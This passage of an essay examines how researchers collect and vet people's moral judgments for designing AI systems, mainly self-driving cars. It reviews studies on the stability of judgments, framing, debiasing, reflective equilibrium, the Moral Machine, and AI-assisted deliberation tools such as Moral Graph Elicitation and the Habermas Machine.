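Attention checks can be very simple. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Two of the 60 pairs in each session included a patient whose life the transplant would shorten. Anyone who chose that patient had probably not read the description, so the researchers discarded their answers from that session. In the larger of the two studies, participants also had to confirm each choice. They went back in fewer than 2% of trials, which suggests that they rarely clicked on the wrong patient by accident.

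Strict checks and repeated sessions shrink the sample, however. *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study, began with 1,410 participants. Of these, 1,227 passed every attention check, but only 404 of those completed at least three sessions. The people who remained probably had more time and patience than average, and a study like this could easily lose a truck driver who works nights.

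Other procedures try to improve the answer itself. Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that drawing people's attention to framing reduces its effect without making them reason analytically. That evidence comes from a study of climate change perception, so someone still has to test whether the reminder works for moral verdicts about cars.

To reduce overconfidence, they suggest telling participants that a question is controversial or asking them to consider the opposite answer. This fits poorly with their definition of an intuition as a quick and confident judgment. A participant who has considered the opposite answer has deliberated, so her new answer is a reflective judgment. It may well be better, but researchers who use this remedy can't claim to be collecting only intuitions. They could instead record the quick answer with a confidence rating, ask the participant to consider the opposite,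 and keep both answers.

### Do confident judgments last?

Cecchini and his co-authors say that substantial evidence supports their claim that strong intuitions last. Sceptics reply that people's intuitions about cases vary with irrelevant factors, such as the order of the cases, and that nobody can tell in advance which intuitions will vary.

Wright challenged the sceptics in *On intuitional stability* (2010). Her two studies suggested that intuitions about concrete cases are often stable, and that people can tell, to some extent, which of their own are. If this holds for judgments about AI, asking people how confident they are could replace some expensive retesting.

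The philosopher Joshua Knobe (2020), in *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable*, also thinks the sceptics have overstated their case. He points out that an important study that seemed to show intuitions were unstable has failed to replicate, though he is very uncertain how to explain the stability.

But a group's average can stay the same while individuals change their answers, for example if ten people switch from yes to no and ten others switch from no to yes. To find out whether individuals' judgments are stable, researchers have to ask the same people again.

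In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong gave 288 people, nearly all of them British, the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could save five people by causing the death of one. Participants rated whether the person should do it, from 1 (definitely should) to 7 (definitely should not). The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that people would be less likely to recognise the stories.

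On average, 14% of participants switched from one side of the scale to the other on a given dilemma, with a range of 8% to 20% across the six dilemmas. Across all six, 54% switched sides at least once. The average switch was large, at 3.56 points on the seven-point scale.

Rehren (2020) found that judgments about killing one person to save five were about as stable as responses to items from two moral questionnaires. One of these was the Morality-as-Cooperation Questionnaire, which is based on the theory that Cecchini and his co-authors use to argue that moral judgments favour cooperation. General statements about cooperation therefore don't seem to be a safer source of lasting judgments than these dilemmas, even though the dilemmas may be unusually hard to judge.

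None of this refutes the claim about confident judgments, because Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong didn't ask participants how confident they were. Most of the reversals might have come from people who were unsure both times. A project that plans to filter judgments by confidence should collect a confidence rating with every answer and retest participants to check whether the confident answers change less often.

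### The same choice up to twenty times

The kidney studies show in more detail who changes their answers and when. The larger study by Boerstler and colleagues analyzed the 52 people who answered enough questions. They took part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six pairs of patients appeared twice in every session, and the researchers shuffled the order of the patients and of the facts about them.

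Three of these pairs were easy, in that nearly everyone chose the same patient, and people stuck to their own usual choice at least 99% of the time. The other three pairs divided the participants. In one, the first patient would gain ten years of life, had waited five years and had an elderly dependant. The second would gain twenty years, had waited three and had no elderly dependants. The patients also differed in weight and in how much they could work after the transplant. The first patient received 52.9% of the choices.

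In the three divisive pairs, people departed from their own usual choice in 12% to 14% of their answers. This is more inconsistent than it sounds, because the measure cannot exceed 50%. A person's usual choice is the one they make more often, so even someone who decided twenty answers by coin toss would score about 41% on average. Someone who departs from their usual choice 14% of the time has a 24% chance of giving different answers on any two occasions (2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24).

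Only five of the 52 people were perfectly consistent on all six pairs, but a single inconsistent answer out of up to 120 was enough to fail.

Rushing doesn't seem to explain why people wavered. For the pair described above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they stuck to it. The number of facts to compare doesn't explain it either, because the patients in one of the easy pairs also differed on all five facts.

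The best explanation is that people waver on close calls. Boerstler and his co-authors estimated how much weight each participant gave to each feature, such as years of life gained. A patient's priority score is the sum of these weights multiplied by the patient's features:

priority = (weight₁ × feature₁) + (weight₂ × feature₂) + …

The closer the two patients' scores were, the less stable the participant's choice tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.54 between score difference and stability in the divisive pairs. Some of this correlation may come from how the researchers estimated the weights. They used all of a participant's answers, including those to the repeated pairs, so someone who wavered on a pair would tend to get similar scores for its two patients. Keswani and colleagues avoided this by estimating the weights only from pairs they did not repeat, and they still found that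 people wavered more on close calls.

A simple rule that discards unstable judgments would keep the easy cases, on which people already agree, and remove the hard cases, where a designer most needs guidance. Boerstler and colleagues point out that answers to hard cases are also the most informative about where a person draws the line between two options.

Some people may change their answers without changing their views. For example, someone who thinks two patients have equally strong claims may pick one today and the other tomorrow. Researchers could allow for this by adding an answer such as "either choice would be acceptable". In a driving study, designers could take this answer to mean that other considerations, such as cost, may decide between two manoeuvres.

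Boerstler and his co-authors also tested whether people decided the same way from one session to the next. They trained a separate statistical model on each session's 60 answers and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person made the same prediction for 79.6% of pairs, and models of different people did so for 73.4%. The way a person decided in one session thus seemed only slightly closer to how they decided in another session than to how other people decided.

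Part of this disagreement comes from the method. The researchers also simulated participants who followed a fixed rule, such as always choosing the patient who had waited longer and using other features only to break ties. Even for them, models trained on different sessions agreed on only 88.6% of pairs, because 60 answers are not enough to identify a rule precisely. Real people therefore fell about nine percentage points short of the agreement that perfect consistency would produce, rather than the full twenty.

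### Random error or a change of mind

If someone answers differently a week later, they may have made a mistake or changed their mind. Asking a third time helps to distinguish the two.

Suppose researchers ask 100 cyclists whether an automated car may cross a solid line to give a cyclist more room. All 100 think it may, but each has a 10% chance of saying no by mistake every time they are asked. In the first week, 90 say yes and 10 say no. In the second, nine of the 90 switch to no and nine of the 10 switch to yes, so 18 people have changed their answers.

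In the third week, about eight of the nine people who mistakenly switched to no in the second week return to yes, and about one of the nine who had returned to yes mistakenly answers no again. So nine of the 18 people who changed their answers in the second week change them again. This share is one half whatever the chance of error, as long as errors are independent and equally likely for everyone. If the 18 had instead changed their minds permanently and nobody made errors, none would change again.

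Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong invited their participants back for a third round and included 241 of them in the analysis. People who had reversed a judgment between the first two rounds had about five times the odds of reversing it again, compared with the odds of a reversal among people who had not. They concluded that the earlier changes did not generally last, which counts against the idea that people had changed their minds for good reasons.

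This conclusion seems somewhat too strong. Overall, 12% of judgments reversed between the second and third rounds, so fivefold odds imply that roughly a third of the earlier reversals reversed again. Pure error would have reversed half of them. The estimate is rough because the odds come from a model that adjusts for differences between people and dilemmas, and because some people moved to the midpoint instead of back across it. Still, it suggests that a fair number of the changes lasted at least a week, although some participants may have just remembered their latest answer.

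Only about 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds came from participants who said they had changed their mind after thinking about or discussing the dilemmas. Reasons may have played a larger role than this figure suggests, since people are often wrong about why they judge as they do.

Keswani and colleagues looked for lasting changes in how people decide. Their 404 participants chose between kidney patients in three to five sessions, and on average changed their answers to repeated pairs between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair. The researchers then split participants at the median on two measures, the stability of their answers and the stability of the models that best predicted those answers. Because a median split counts about half the sample as unstable on each measure, the group sizes do not show how common instability is.

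People with stable answers relied more and more on the feature that mattered most to them. People who were unstable on both measures kept changing how much weight they gave to different features. AI models, each trained on one person's answers, also made more mistakes in predicting this group's answers. For one type of model, the error rate was 16 percentage points higher for this group than for people who were stable on both measures.

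A participant who comes to rely on fewer features may be tired, or she may have worked out what matters to her. Her earlier answers are better evidence of what she thinks in the first case, and her later answers are better in the second. Keswani and his co-authors acknowledge that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, and recommend asking people for their reasons as well. Their sessions also took place within about two weeks, so they provide little evidence about whether a judgment will last for the years that a car stays on the road.

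For the same reason, asking many times and averaging the answers isn't enough. *Towards Stable Preferences for Stakeholder-aligned Machine Learning* (2024) proposes repeated sampling so that the results are more likely to reflect deeply held views than fleeting judgments. This works well against random error. But if a cyclist says yes in four sessions, hears a good argument and says no in the next four, her average makes her look undecided when she has held two clear views in succession.

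### Wording, order and moving pictures

A judgment can be steady from week to week and still depend on how the researcher described the case. But even a clear framing effect can leave most people's judgments unchanged. Suppose half the participants read that a manoeuvre saves nine people out of ten, and the other half read that one of the ten dies. If 70% of the first group and 60% of the second approve, the wording has clearly had an effect. Yet if no one is swayed in the opposite direction, 90% of people would give the same answer under either description.

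Wording might also push different people in opposite directions, and comparing averages would then miss some of its effect. To detect this, researchers can show the same people both wordings a week apart. They also need a control group that sees the same wording twice, because some people will reverse their judgments anyway. If 20% reverse when the wording changes and 14% when it doesn't, the wording explains only about six percentage points.

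Order effects are less obviously a fault. Someone who has just judged a car speeding past a school may, for example, judge the next speeding car more harshly because the first case reminded her of a real danger. *Ordering effects, updating effects, and the specter of global skepticism* (2017) criticises the argument that intuitions must be unreliable because the order of cases influences them. The argument needs a principle linking order effects to unreliability. On one reading that principle is false, and on the other it requires order effects for which there is only weak evidence. Researchers can still randomise the order so that no case systematically benefits from its position.

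The way a scenario is presented can also affect people's judgments. In the traffic scenes described earlier, philosophers reached opposite verdicts on rule-breaking drivers depending on whether they read text or watched video. *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles* (Gros, Kester and colleagues, 2025) compared simple black-and-white drawings with three-dimensional animations of driving scenarios. In both formats, participants were observers and rated which considerations should guide the car. The researchers avoided virtual reality because it would have put participants in the place of a driver or pedestrian.

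Participants who saw the animations gave more priority to physical damage and people's vulnerability, and less to preserving the car. They also agreed more on whether the list of considerations was complete. The two formats produced a similar number of new considerations, but a larger share of participants suggested them after watching the animations.

Gros and colleagues describe the answers to the animations as more utilitarian, by which they largely mean more concerned with reducing harm. The label is questionable, since someone who believes in individual rights would also put a pedestrian's safety before damage to a car. Whatever the label, a car designed using the answers to the drawings would probably give more weight to avoiding damage to itself than one designed using the answers to the animations.

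Either the animation or the drawings could be the biased format. The animation shows speed and distance, which people need in order to judge a risk, but it also adds colour, depth, background and movement, and may arouse stronger emotions. The experiment changed all of these at once, so it can't show whether participants who saw the animation understood the danger better or were more upset by it. Researchers could test the first explanation by asking both groups to estimate the car's speed, and by adding the speed and distance to the drawings. If the groups' priorities then no longer differed, the missing information probably caused the original difference.

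### Reducing prejudice

Cecchini and colleagues are optimistic that researchers can also reduce prejudice. They cite research suggesting that implicit prejudices, which people may hold without noticing or endorsing them, change readily with the environment. An experimenter could make participants aware of possible sources of prejudice, give them a goal that works against a stereotype, or show them pictures of admired members of a stereotyped group, such as famous African Americans. The aim is to suspend the prejudice while participants judge.

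The evidence they describe concerns implicit bias, and a change in implicit bias may not change a moral verdict. Someone may associate a group with danger slightly less after seeing the pictures and still judge a driver from that group just as harshly. A direct test would randomly assign participants to see either the pictures or neutral ones, then have them judge identical driving by people from different groups. The method works for this purpose only if the gap between verdicts on different groups is smaller among participants who saw the pictures.

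A temporary effect conflicts with the requirement that judgments be stable, even if it gives the researchers the one good answer they need. If the prejudice returns within a week, a retest will show a reversal, and a strict stability filter will discard the improved judgment. Participants might also reject a design goal that was based on views they held for only one afternoon.

Leaving out the information that triggers the prejudice is often more dependable. If the vignette doesn't mention a driver's ethnicity, participants can't treat him differently because of it, although they may still imagine one. The researcher has to decide that the omitted characteristic is irrelevant to the case, which is easy to defend for ethnicity but much harder for some other characteristics.

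### Who decides what counts as a bias

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether the public thinks a self-driving car may consider people's ages in an emergency. She regards any preference for the young as prejudice and removes the answers that show it. Only answers from people who think age should not matter remain. She reports that the public's unbiased judgments oppose age discrimination, but she got this result because of how she chose which answers to remove.

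The circularity objection is that a method meant to discover moral values has to assume some of them to decide which judgments to trust. A related worry is that debiasing can become a way to manipulate participants into agreeing with the researchers.

Cecchini and colleagues reply that no study of moral judgment can be neutral, since even choosing which facts to include in a case requires a view about what is relevant. They think it is better to rely openly on the standards of liberal democracy and scientific practice than to let arbitrary values influence the study unnoticed. They say this allows reasonable disagreement about more specific values, and they accept that what counts as a bias is partly debatable.

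The reply works when the assumed norm is widely accepted and the study asks about something else. A researcher can assume that people of every ethnicity count equally and still learn a lot about how cars should treat cyclists. The reply is much weaker when the norm itself is in dispute. In the kidney studies, the patients differed in traits such as weight, past drinking and criminal record. Some people think a criminal record should affect who gets a kidney, and others strongly disagree. A commitment to equal dignity doesn't settle whether the first group is prejudiced or has a defensible view about what people deserve. It also doesn't settle whether the preference for saving a child over an old person is prejudiced or defensible.

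The circularity is more serious for some corrections than for others. *The (un)reliability of moral judgments*, a review posted on an online forum, distinguishes between judging the same proposition differently at different times and responding to factors that seem morally irrelevant on reflection. Repeating a case can reveal an inconsistency without any view about which answer is right, because we need to assume only that the same facts deserve the same verdict, which hardly anyone would deny. Identifying a morally irrelevant factor, however, requires a moral view about which factors are relevant.

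Correcting a misreading, excluding someone who didn't read the question, and checking whether two wordings describe the same situation require only facts. If someone answers the two wordings differently, though, this check doesn't show which answer to keep. Correcting prejudice requires a moral standard, because someone has to decide which differences between people may affect a judgment.

Correcting for hindsight can involve both factual and moral claims. Telling participants that overtaking carried a one-in-a-thousand risk of a crash corrects a factual mistake, but telling them to ignore the crash when deciding how much to blame the driver takes a side in the dispute about moral luck. Overconfidence is similar. It is a fact that people disagree about a case, but whether that should make anyone less certain depends on how people should respond to disagreement.

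Researchers can therefore apply the factual corrections to everyone and treat the moral ones as assumptions to test. In the study about age, they would analyse the answers with and without the preference for the young and publish both results. If both results support the same design goal, the dispute about prejudice makes no practical difference. If they don't, people who disagree with the researcher's standard can see what it changed.

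## Justifying the judgments to other people

A judgment can pass every check for bias and instability and still be of little use to anyone else. Suppose a cyclist confidently says, three times in a month, that an automated car wronged her by passing too close. Her judgment is stable, and nobody has found a prejudice behind it. But until she can explain why the pass was wrong, a passenger who thinks the car drove well has no reason to change his mind, and an engineer doesn't know what the car should have done instead.

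Cecchini and colleagues call the step of supplying those reasons "justification". The justification is inter-subjective if other people can examine the reasons, contest them and perhaps accept them.

### From a verdict to a principle

Justifying a judgment begins with finding the feature of the case it depends on. Say the car overtook the cyclist at 50 kilometres an hour and left her 80 centimetres. An interviewer can change one fact at a time and ask her again. She would not have minded the 80 centimetres if she had been waiting at a red light and the car had rolled up beside her. She also would not have minded being overtaken at the same speed with two metres to spare. She objects to a fast pass that leaves her no margin if she wobbles or steers round a pothole. She can now state the general principle that a car should leave a moving cyclist at least 1.5 metres when it overtakes.

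She then tests the principle on a new case. A car is behind a cyclist on a long hill, in a narrow lane with a solid centre line. It can't leave 1.5 metres without crossing the line, so it follows at walking pace to the top while a queue builds. The cyclist thinks this is absurd if the oncoming lane is visibly empty. She keeps that judgment and revises the principle to let the car cross the line to leave 1.5 metres when the way is visibly clear.

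In another case, the rider ahead has just gone through a red light and made a pedestrian jump back. She first thinks he has forfeited his 1.5 metres and the car may squeeze past. The principle implies that it may not, so she looks for a difference that would justify an exception. But a close pass wouldn't protect the pedestrian, and it would put this rider at the same risk as it would put her, to save the same few seconds. She also wouldn't let a car brush past a man on foot because he had jaywalked a minute earlier, so this time she keeps the principle and gives up her first judgment.

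Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, after the state it aims to reach. John Rawls described an early version in 1951 and named it in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). *Reflective Equilibrium* (Baderin, 2017) describes it as moving back and forth between principles and considered judgments, revising either where necessary, until they support one another as firmly as possible. For Rawls, considered judgments come from people who are impartial, know the relevant facts and have made a serious effort to overcome prejudice.

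Norman Daniels, who developed the method furthest, distinguished a narrow version from a wide one. The narrow version includes only judgments and principles, while the wide version adds rival principles and background theories, both moral and factual. In the cyclist's case, the factual background would include evidence about how far riders swerve and how a car's speed affects their injuries. If speed turned out to matter much more than distance, she would have to add a speed limit to her principle, even though the old principle fitted all her judgments.

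Daniels used the wide version to answer the objection that the method merely makes people's existing beliefs more consistent. This answers the objection only in part, because someone whose background theories are as prejudiced as their judgments can still make them all fit together.

Baderin also objects to starting only from confident judgments, as Cecchini and his co-authors do. Following the philosopher Carl Knight, she argues that this filter removes judgments before anyone has compared them with principles. The cyclist may have been unsure about the solid line, yet that case improved her principle. A sensible compromise would be to draft principles from confident judgments and then test them against the uncertain ones.

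### Who has to be convinced

So far the cyclist has had to convince only herself. Most philosophers understand the method this way, and Baderin quotes the philosopher T. M. Scanlon calling it "essentially a first-person enterprise". But a design goal for a car on public roads has to be acceptable to other people too, and views differ on which people.

Cecchini and his co-authors have researchers present their reasons to the scientific community, which is good at noticing a gap in an argument or a principle with absurd implications. But the cyclist isn't part of that community, and few of its members will know her road. If the researchers misunderstood her objection, their academic critics could easily miss the mistake. The wider public has a say only later, in political deliberation.

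Baderin defends a similar division of labour, in which the public supplies judgments about cases and philosophers supply principles and reconcile the two. She argues that the principles philosophers already defend may influence their own judgments about cases. Pflanzer and colleagues found no such effect in their survey of philosophers' judgments about traffic, although the survey could easily have missed one.

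*Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies* (Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane, 2021) proposes a different test. Policymakers, with help from ethicists, other experts and members of the public, would first screen data on public attitudes for unreliability, then check which attitudes cohere with several major ethical theories. An attitude that people with quite different theories can all accept has a better claim to shape policy than one that depends on a single theory.

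Savulescu and his co-authors tried this on the Moral Machine, a website where visitors chose whom an automated car should spare. In the screening step, they noted that about 490,000 visitors had answered questions about themselves. None of six characteristics, including age, gender and income, reversed the direction of any of the nine preferences found in the visitors' choices. Visitors who relied on text and visitors who relied on pictures also answered alike. The philosophers concluded that the preferences were reasonably robust. This is a little generous, because people who seek out such a website may differ from their neighbours in ways those six questions don't capture.

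For the matching step, they took three of the nine preferences and added one from other research, a preference for saving people without disabilities. They compared each with Kantian ethics, utilitarianism and a simplified version of Rawls's contractualism, in which the right choice is the one people would make if they didn't know which person in the dilemma they would be.

| Public preference | Kantian ethics | Utilitarianism | Rawls's contractualism | Result |
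|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Against | For | For | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the young over the old | Against | For | For, at least when the gap is large | Open |
| Save women over men | Against | Against | Against | Rejected |
| Save people without disabilities | Against | Depends on how disability affects well-being | Perhaps, for very severe disabilities | Open |

None of the three theories supports the preference for saving women, so it fails however popular it is. This is probably the method's best result, since it gives policymakers a principled reason to overrule the public that doesn't depend on the policymakers' own opinions. The remaining Moral Machine preferences, such as sparing people of high social status, were not compared with the theories in this way.

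The results for numbers and age are harder to reconcile. In both cases the public and two theories are in favour and one theory is against, yet Savulescu and colleagues treat only the result for numbers as more or less settled. Their reason comes from an earlier study about which infants to save when resources are scarce. Only two of its 109 participants would toss a coin between saving one life and saving five. Participants also favoured the infant who would live longer when the gap was large, but tended to prefer a coin toss if one would live to 40 and the other to 41. The philosophers suggest that a car might likewise save a 10-year-old over an 80-year-old, but toss a coin between a 10-year-old and a 20-year-old.

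That is a reasonable refinement, but it means that counting the theories that support a preference isn't enough. Somebody has to judge how strongly each theory supports it, and the philosophers admit they have no ready method for cases where theories conflict. The contractualist position on age also rests partly on what participants in that study chose, so some of the apparent agreement between public attitudes and ethical theory is agreement between two sets of survey answers. A stricter test would be to work out what each theory implies before looking at any survey.

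The approach has since been applied beyond cars. In *Collective reflective equilibrium, algorithmic bioethics and complex ethics*, Savulescu (2025) used it to derive an algorithm for allocating ventilators in the pandemic.

A third group of philosophers would justify moral judgments to the people who have to live with the result. In the discourse ethics of Jürgen Habermas, a norm is valid only if everyone affected by it could agree to it as a participant in a practical discussion. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), similarly holds that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any principles for regulating behaviour that no one could reasonably reject. Habermas expects real discussion, because people can't be trusted to represent one another's interests in their heads, whereas a single person can carry out Scanlon's test by thinking about everybody's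 position.

A cyclist could object to a rule that lets automated cars pass cyclists closely because it exposes her to serious injury and frequent fear. A passenger could object to the opposite rule because he would arrive a minute later. Scanlon compares such objections one person at a time, so a thousand passengers who each lose a minute don't add up to an objection stronger than hers, and she can reasonably reject the rule that allows close passing. A utilitarian would add up the minutes and might favor that rule if there were enough passengers.

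This way of reasoning can rule out too much. Any set of traffic rules will eventually lead to someone's death, and that person's complaint is greater than anybody's complaint about delay. If the greatest complaint always prevailed, no rule that allowed cars would pass. A common reply is to assess complaints before anyone knows who will be hurt, when each person faces a tiny risk and also benefits from transport. But a pedestrian who never uses a car bears the risk and gets much less of the benefit, so the reply works less well for her.

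Nobody could convene everyone affected by automated cars, and those people would rarely all agree, but researchers can put a proposed reason to the people who would lose most if designers acted on it. A rider who hears that 80 centimetres is plenty of room may point out that drain covers force her to swerve. Researchers are unlikely to learn this from a referee or an ethical theory, which is a strong reason to involve affected people before the political stage.

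### Whether argument improves judgment

All three approaches assume that judgments get better when people have to defend them. Cecchini and his co-authors base this on the work of Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who argue that human reasoning evolved mainly to persuade others and to assess their arguments. If so, people will be biased and rather lazy when they produce arguments alone, but more exacting when they hear someone else's.

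Cecchini and his co-authors identify three benefits of this. Critics catch mistakes that the author of an argument overlooks. When many people contribute short arguments to a conversation, they can build a long and robust argument with little effort from each. And since people are easier to persuade when a speaker starts from what they already believe, speakers have an incentive to make their own views coherent.

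In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Emmanuel Trouche and colleagues compared how people produce arguments with how they assess them. Participants wrote arguments for their answers to reasoning problems, then assessed arguments that supposedly came from other people. One of these was their own. Among those who didn't notice, 56% in one experiment and 58% in another rejected the argument they had written. They were more likely to reject it if their answer had been wrong.

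Groups can benefit a great deal when their members justify their judgments to each other. In *Collaborative Reasoning* (1998), David Moshman and Molly Geil gave students a version of the Wason selection task, a logic puzzle in which people decide which of four cards to turn over to test whether a rule is false. Only 9% of students who worked alone solved it, compared with 75% of groups of five or six.

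A group might do better just because it is more likely to contain someone who knows the answer. If each member has a 9% chance of solving the puzzle alone, the chance that at least one of five would do so is

1 − 0.91⁵ = 0.38,

and for a group of six it is 0.43. The groups did much better than that, so discussion seems to have helped some of them to find an answer that no member would have found alone. The comparison is rough, because only 32 students worked alone and their true success rate could have been a good deal higher than 9%.

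The puzzle has a correct answer, however, and a student who finds it can show the others why it is correct. People who disagree about whether a car should favour the young have no such proof to offer. Success at logic puzzles is therefore good evidence that discussion can expose contradictions and factual errors in moral arguments, but much weaker evidence that it leads people to the right values.

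Discussion can also make people more extreme. In *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (2007), David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together 63 residents of two Colorado cities, liberal Boulder and conservative Colorado Springs. They discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples in ten small groups, each from a single city. Afterwards the Boulder groups were more liberal, the Colorado Springs groups were more conservative, and opinions within the groups varied less. Research on citizens' assemblies, which bring together a more varied public, has found both polarisation and convergence.

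Members of a like-minded group hear many arguments for what they already think and few against it. An academic field can be like-minded too, so arguing in front of other researchers may strengthen an assumption they all share. A project on passing distances would benefit from argument only if cyclists, drivers and people who neither cycle nor drive took part in the same discussion.

### Reasons invented afterwards

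This step would be hard to defend if people's reasons had nothing to do with their judgments. Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case for this in *The Emotional Dog and Its Rational Tail* (2001). He argued that moral judgments usually come from quick intuitions, and that people then look for reasons much as a lawyer looks for arguments to support a client. In one of his stories, an adult brother and sister have sex once, in secret, with contraception, and suffer no harm. Many people immediately say this was wrong, citing birth defects or emotional damage. When reminded that the story rules out both, they keep their judgment but can't give a reason for it.

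The example is less clear than it looks. In *The Curious Tale of Julie and Mark* (2015), Royzman, Kim and Leeman found that many participants didn't believe the act would be harmless. So they did have a reason for their judgment, but the experimenter didn't accept it.

Marc Hauser and colleagues found a similar gap in *A Dissociation Between Moral Judgments and Justifications* (2007), using cases that don't depend on such an unbelievable assumption. In one, a passenger on a runaway train can turn it onto a side track, where it will kill one person instead of five, and 85% of respondents thought this was permissible. In another, a man can stop the train by pushing a stranger in front of it, and only 12% thought this was permissible. Most people asked to explain why they judged the cases differently couldn't give an adequate reason.

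A Swedish experiment is more worrying. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (2012), Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and Thomas Strandberg had 160 people rate their agreement with moral statements on a paper questionnaire. When participants turned the page, a slip of paper peeled away and reversed the meaning of two statements, so that someone who had agreed that something should be forbidden now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted. The researchers then asked participants for their reasons. Sixty-nine percent missed at least one of the two reversals, and many of them argued fluently for the opposite of what they had just said.

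Defenders of justification can reply that a reason doesn't have to cause a judgment in order to support it. A mathematician may guess that a theorem is true and find a proof a year later. The proof played no part in the guess, but it still shows that the guess was right. Similarly, the risk to a wobbling cyclist is a good reason for leaving her more room, even if the original judgment came from anger at the driver.

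This reply works when the only question is whether the rule is good. It doesn't work when researchers use a person's stated reason to predict her judgments about other cases. If anger at being overtaken explains her judgment, rather than danger, she may object just as strongly to a car that leaves two metres, and a rule about distance won't satisfy her. The reply also doesn't help researchers check for bias. Cecchini and his co-authors require an intuition to be free of prejudice and personal interest, and nobody can establish this without knowing what produced the intuition.

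The questionnaire trick suggests that people can argue as easily for one side as for the other. If so, offering a reason is almost no evidence that they are right, and other people have to assess whether the reason is any good. Haidt thought that people seldom change their own minds by private reasoning but often change one another's through conversation, so his theory is a better argument against solitary reflection than against justifying judgments to other people.

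Researchers can also test a stated reason directly. The cyclist says she judges passes by distance, so they show her passes at several distances while keeping the speed and the type of car the same. If her verdicts change with the distance, her explanation is probably accurate. If they change only when an expensive car replaces a cheap one, it isn't, and the researchers should find out why the car's price affects her verdicts before they use them.

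### Value cards and "wiser than" votes

In two procedures from 2024, stakeholders themselves work on the reasons for the judgments, and a language model organises the process. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman designed one of these, Moral Graph Elicitation, to produce values for training chat assistants (*What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, 2024). They tried it with 500 people who resembled the American population in age, sex and political affiliation.

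Each participant chose one of three difficult requests to a chat assistant. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do. A chatbot powered by GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, then interviewed the participant about what the assistant should consider when answering. If a participant offered a slogan, the chatbot asked what good thing lay behind it, or what the participant had paid attention to when making a similar choice themselves.

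The result was a value card with a title, a short summary and a list of things to attend to when choosing. A participant who began with "freedom" might end up with a card about ways to encourage the girl to make her own choice without pushing an agenda. One who began with "authority" might end up with a card about helping her find people with more life experience. Klingefjord and colleagues report that 97% of participants produced a card. The same interview would suit the cyclist who can't name a principle, because she can probably list what a considerate driver watches for.

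Participants next read three short stories, written by GPT-4, in which a person moves from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. The researchers considered one value wiser than another, in a given context, if someone who has learned to choose by it no longer needs the other, because the wiser value clarifies what was important about the other or balances it with something else. When a majority agreed, the researchers drew an arrow from the less wise value to the wiser one.

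The arrows make up the moral graph. The researchers used PageRank, an algorithm developed for ranking web pages, to find the leading values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value that has strong support. If people think B is wiser than A, and others think C is wiser than B, C gets some credit from both judgments.

The final graph had 85 values and 100 arrows. The researchers showed participants their own value's position in the graph, next to one value that others had voted wiser and one that others had voted less wise, and 89% said the position was fair. The researchers also looked at 60 conversations with participants who had had an abortion or considered one. The value these participants most often expressed, "informed autonomy", rose towards the top of the ranking as more votes came in, although nobody had designated them as experts, while in a simple count of votes it slipped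 slightly. This property is attractive, but the evidence for it here is a single example.

The graph warrants caution for several reasons. The 500 participants, with three stories each, cast about 1,500 votes, which is at most 15 per arrow on average. The graph connects only a small fraction of the 3,570 possible pairs among its 85 values. With so few arrows, it has little opportunity to form cycles, in which each value is wiser than the last and the final one leads back to the first. This makes it less encouraging that the graph contained just one small cycle, a result that pleased the researchers.

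The votes may also reflect GPT-4's skill as a writer. The model wrote each story to make the change of values look like a gain in wisdom, and participants saw no argument against it. The questionnaire experiment suggests that people readily go along with a position they are shown. Klingefjord and his co-authors acknowledge that model bias is a risk and that more work is needed on how far a convincing story can sway people. Giving half the participants a story in which the person moves in the opposite direction would help test this. If a majority approved of both changes, the arrow would not be evidence that one value is wiser than the other.

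The method may also lose real disagreements when it turns slogans into values. Klingefjord and his co-authors think that many value conflicts are illusory because one side has offered an ideological statement instead of a value. A participant who starts from "abortion is murder" can end with a card about supporting a girl in distress, which hardly anyone would oppose. But some people mean the statement literally, as a claim about killing, and the card leaves that claim out. There is some evidence against this doubt, since participants whose first messages sounded ideological were just as likely as others to say that their values expressed what they cared about. But they may have been satisfied with the card and still have thought that the real disagreement was missing from the graph.

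A follow-up paper, *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025), uses the procedure as an example of "thick models of value", which are meant to represent people's reasons for choosing as well as their choices. It applies the idea to both institutions and AI systems.

### An AI mediator

The other procedure has a group of people write a common statement. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) presents a system called the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher. It mediates by communicating with each person privately.

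About five people each write a paragraph giving their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually with reasons. One language model drafts many possible group statements. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predicted rankings as votes to pick a winner. The members then rank the best drafts themselves and write criticisms of the winner. The system uses the criticisms to write revised drafts, and the members vote again. The whole round takes about 15 minutes.

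The researchers compared the system with human mediators in 75 groups, and participants preferred the system's statements 56% of the time. The mediators were ordinary participants who had received some training and the promise of a bonus, so the result is weak evidence about how the system compares with professionals. In a separate test, the system revised statements with and without seeing the groups' criticisms, and the groups preferred the revisions that took their criticisms into account.

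Opinions within the groups moved closer together, with agreement rising by about eight points on average. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement by subtracting the minority's share of the group from the majority's, so a group of five that splits three to two scores 20 points, and one that splits four to one scores 60. Each person who joins the majority in such a group adds 40 points, so the average rise is equivalent to one person switching in every fifth discussion. The effect is small, but it didn't appear at all when participants only read and rated each other's opinions. Participants in that comparison couldn't answer one another, though, as they could in a real debate.

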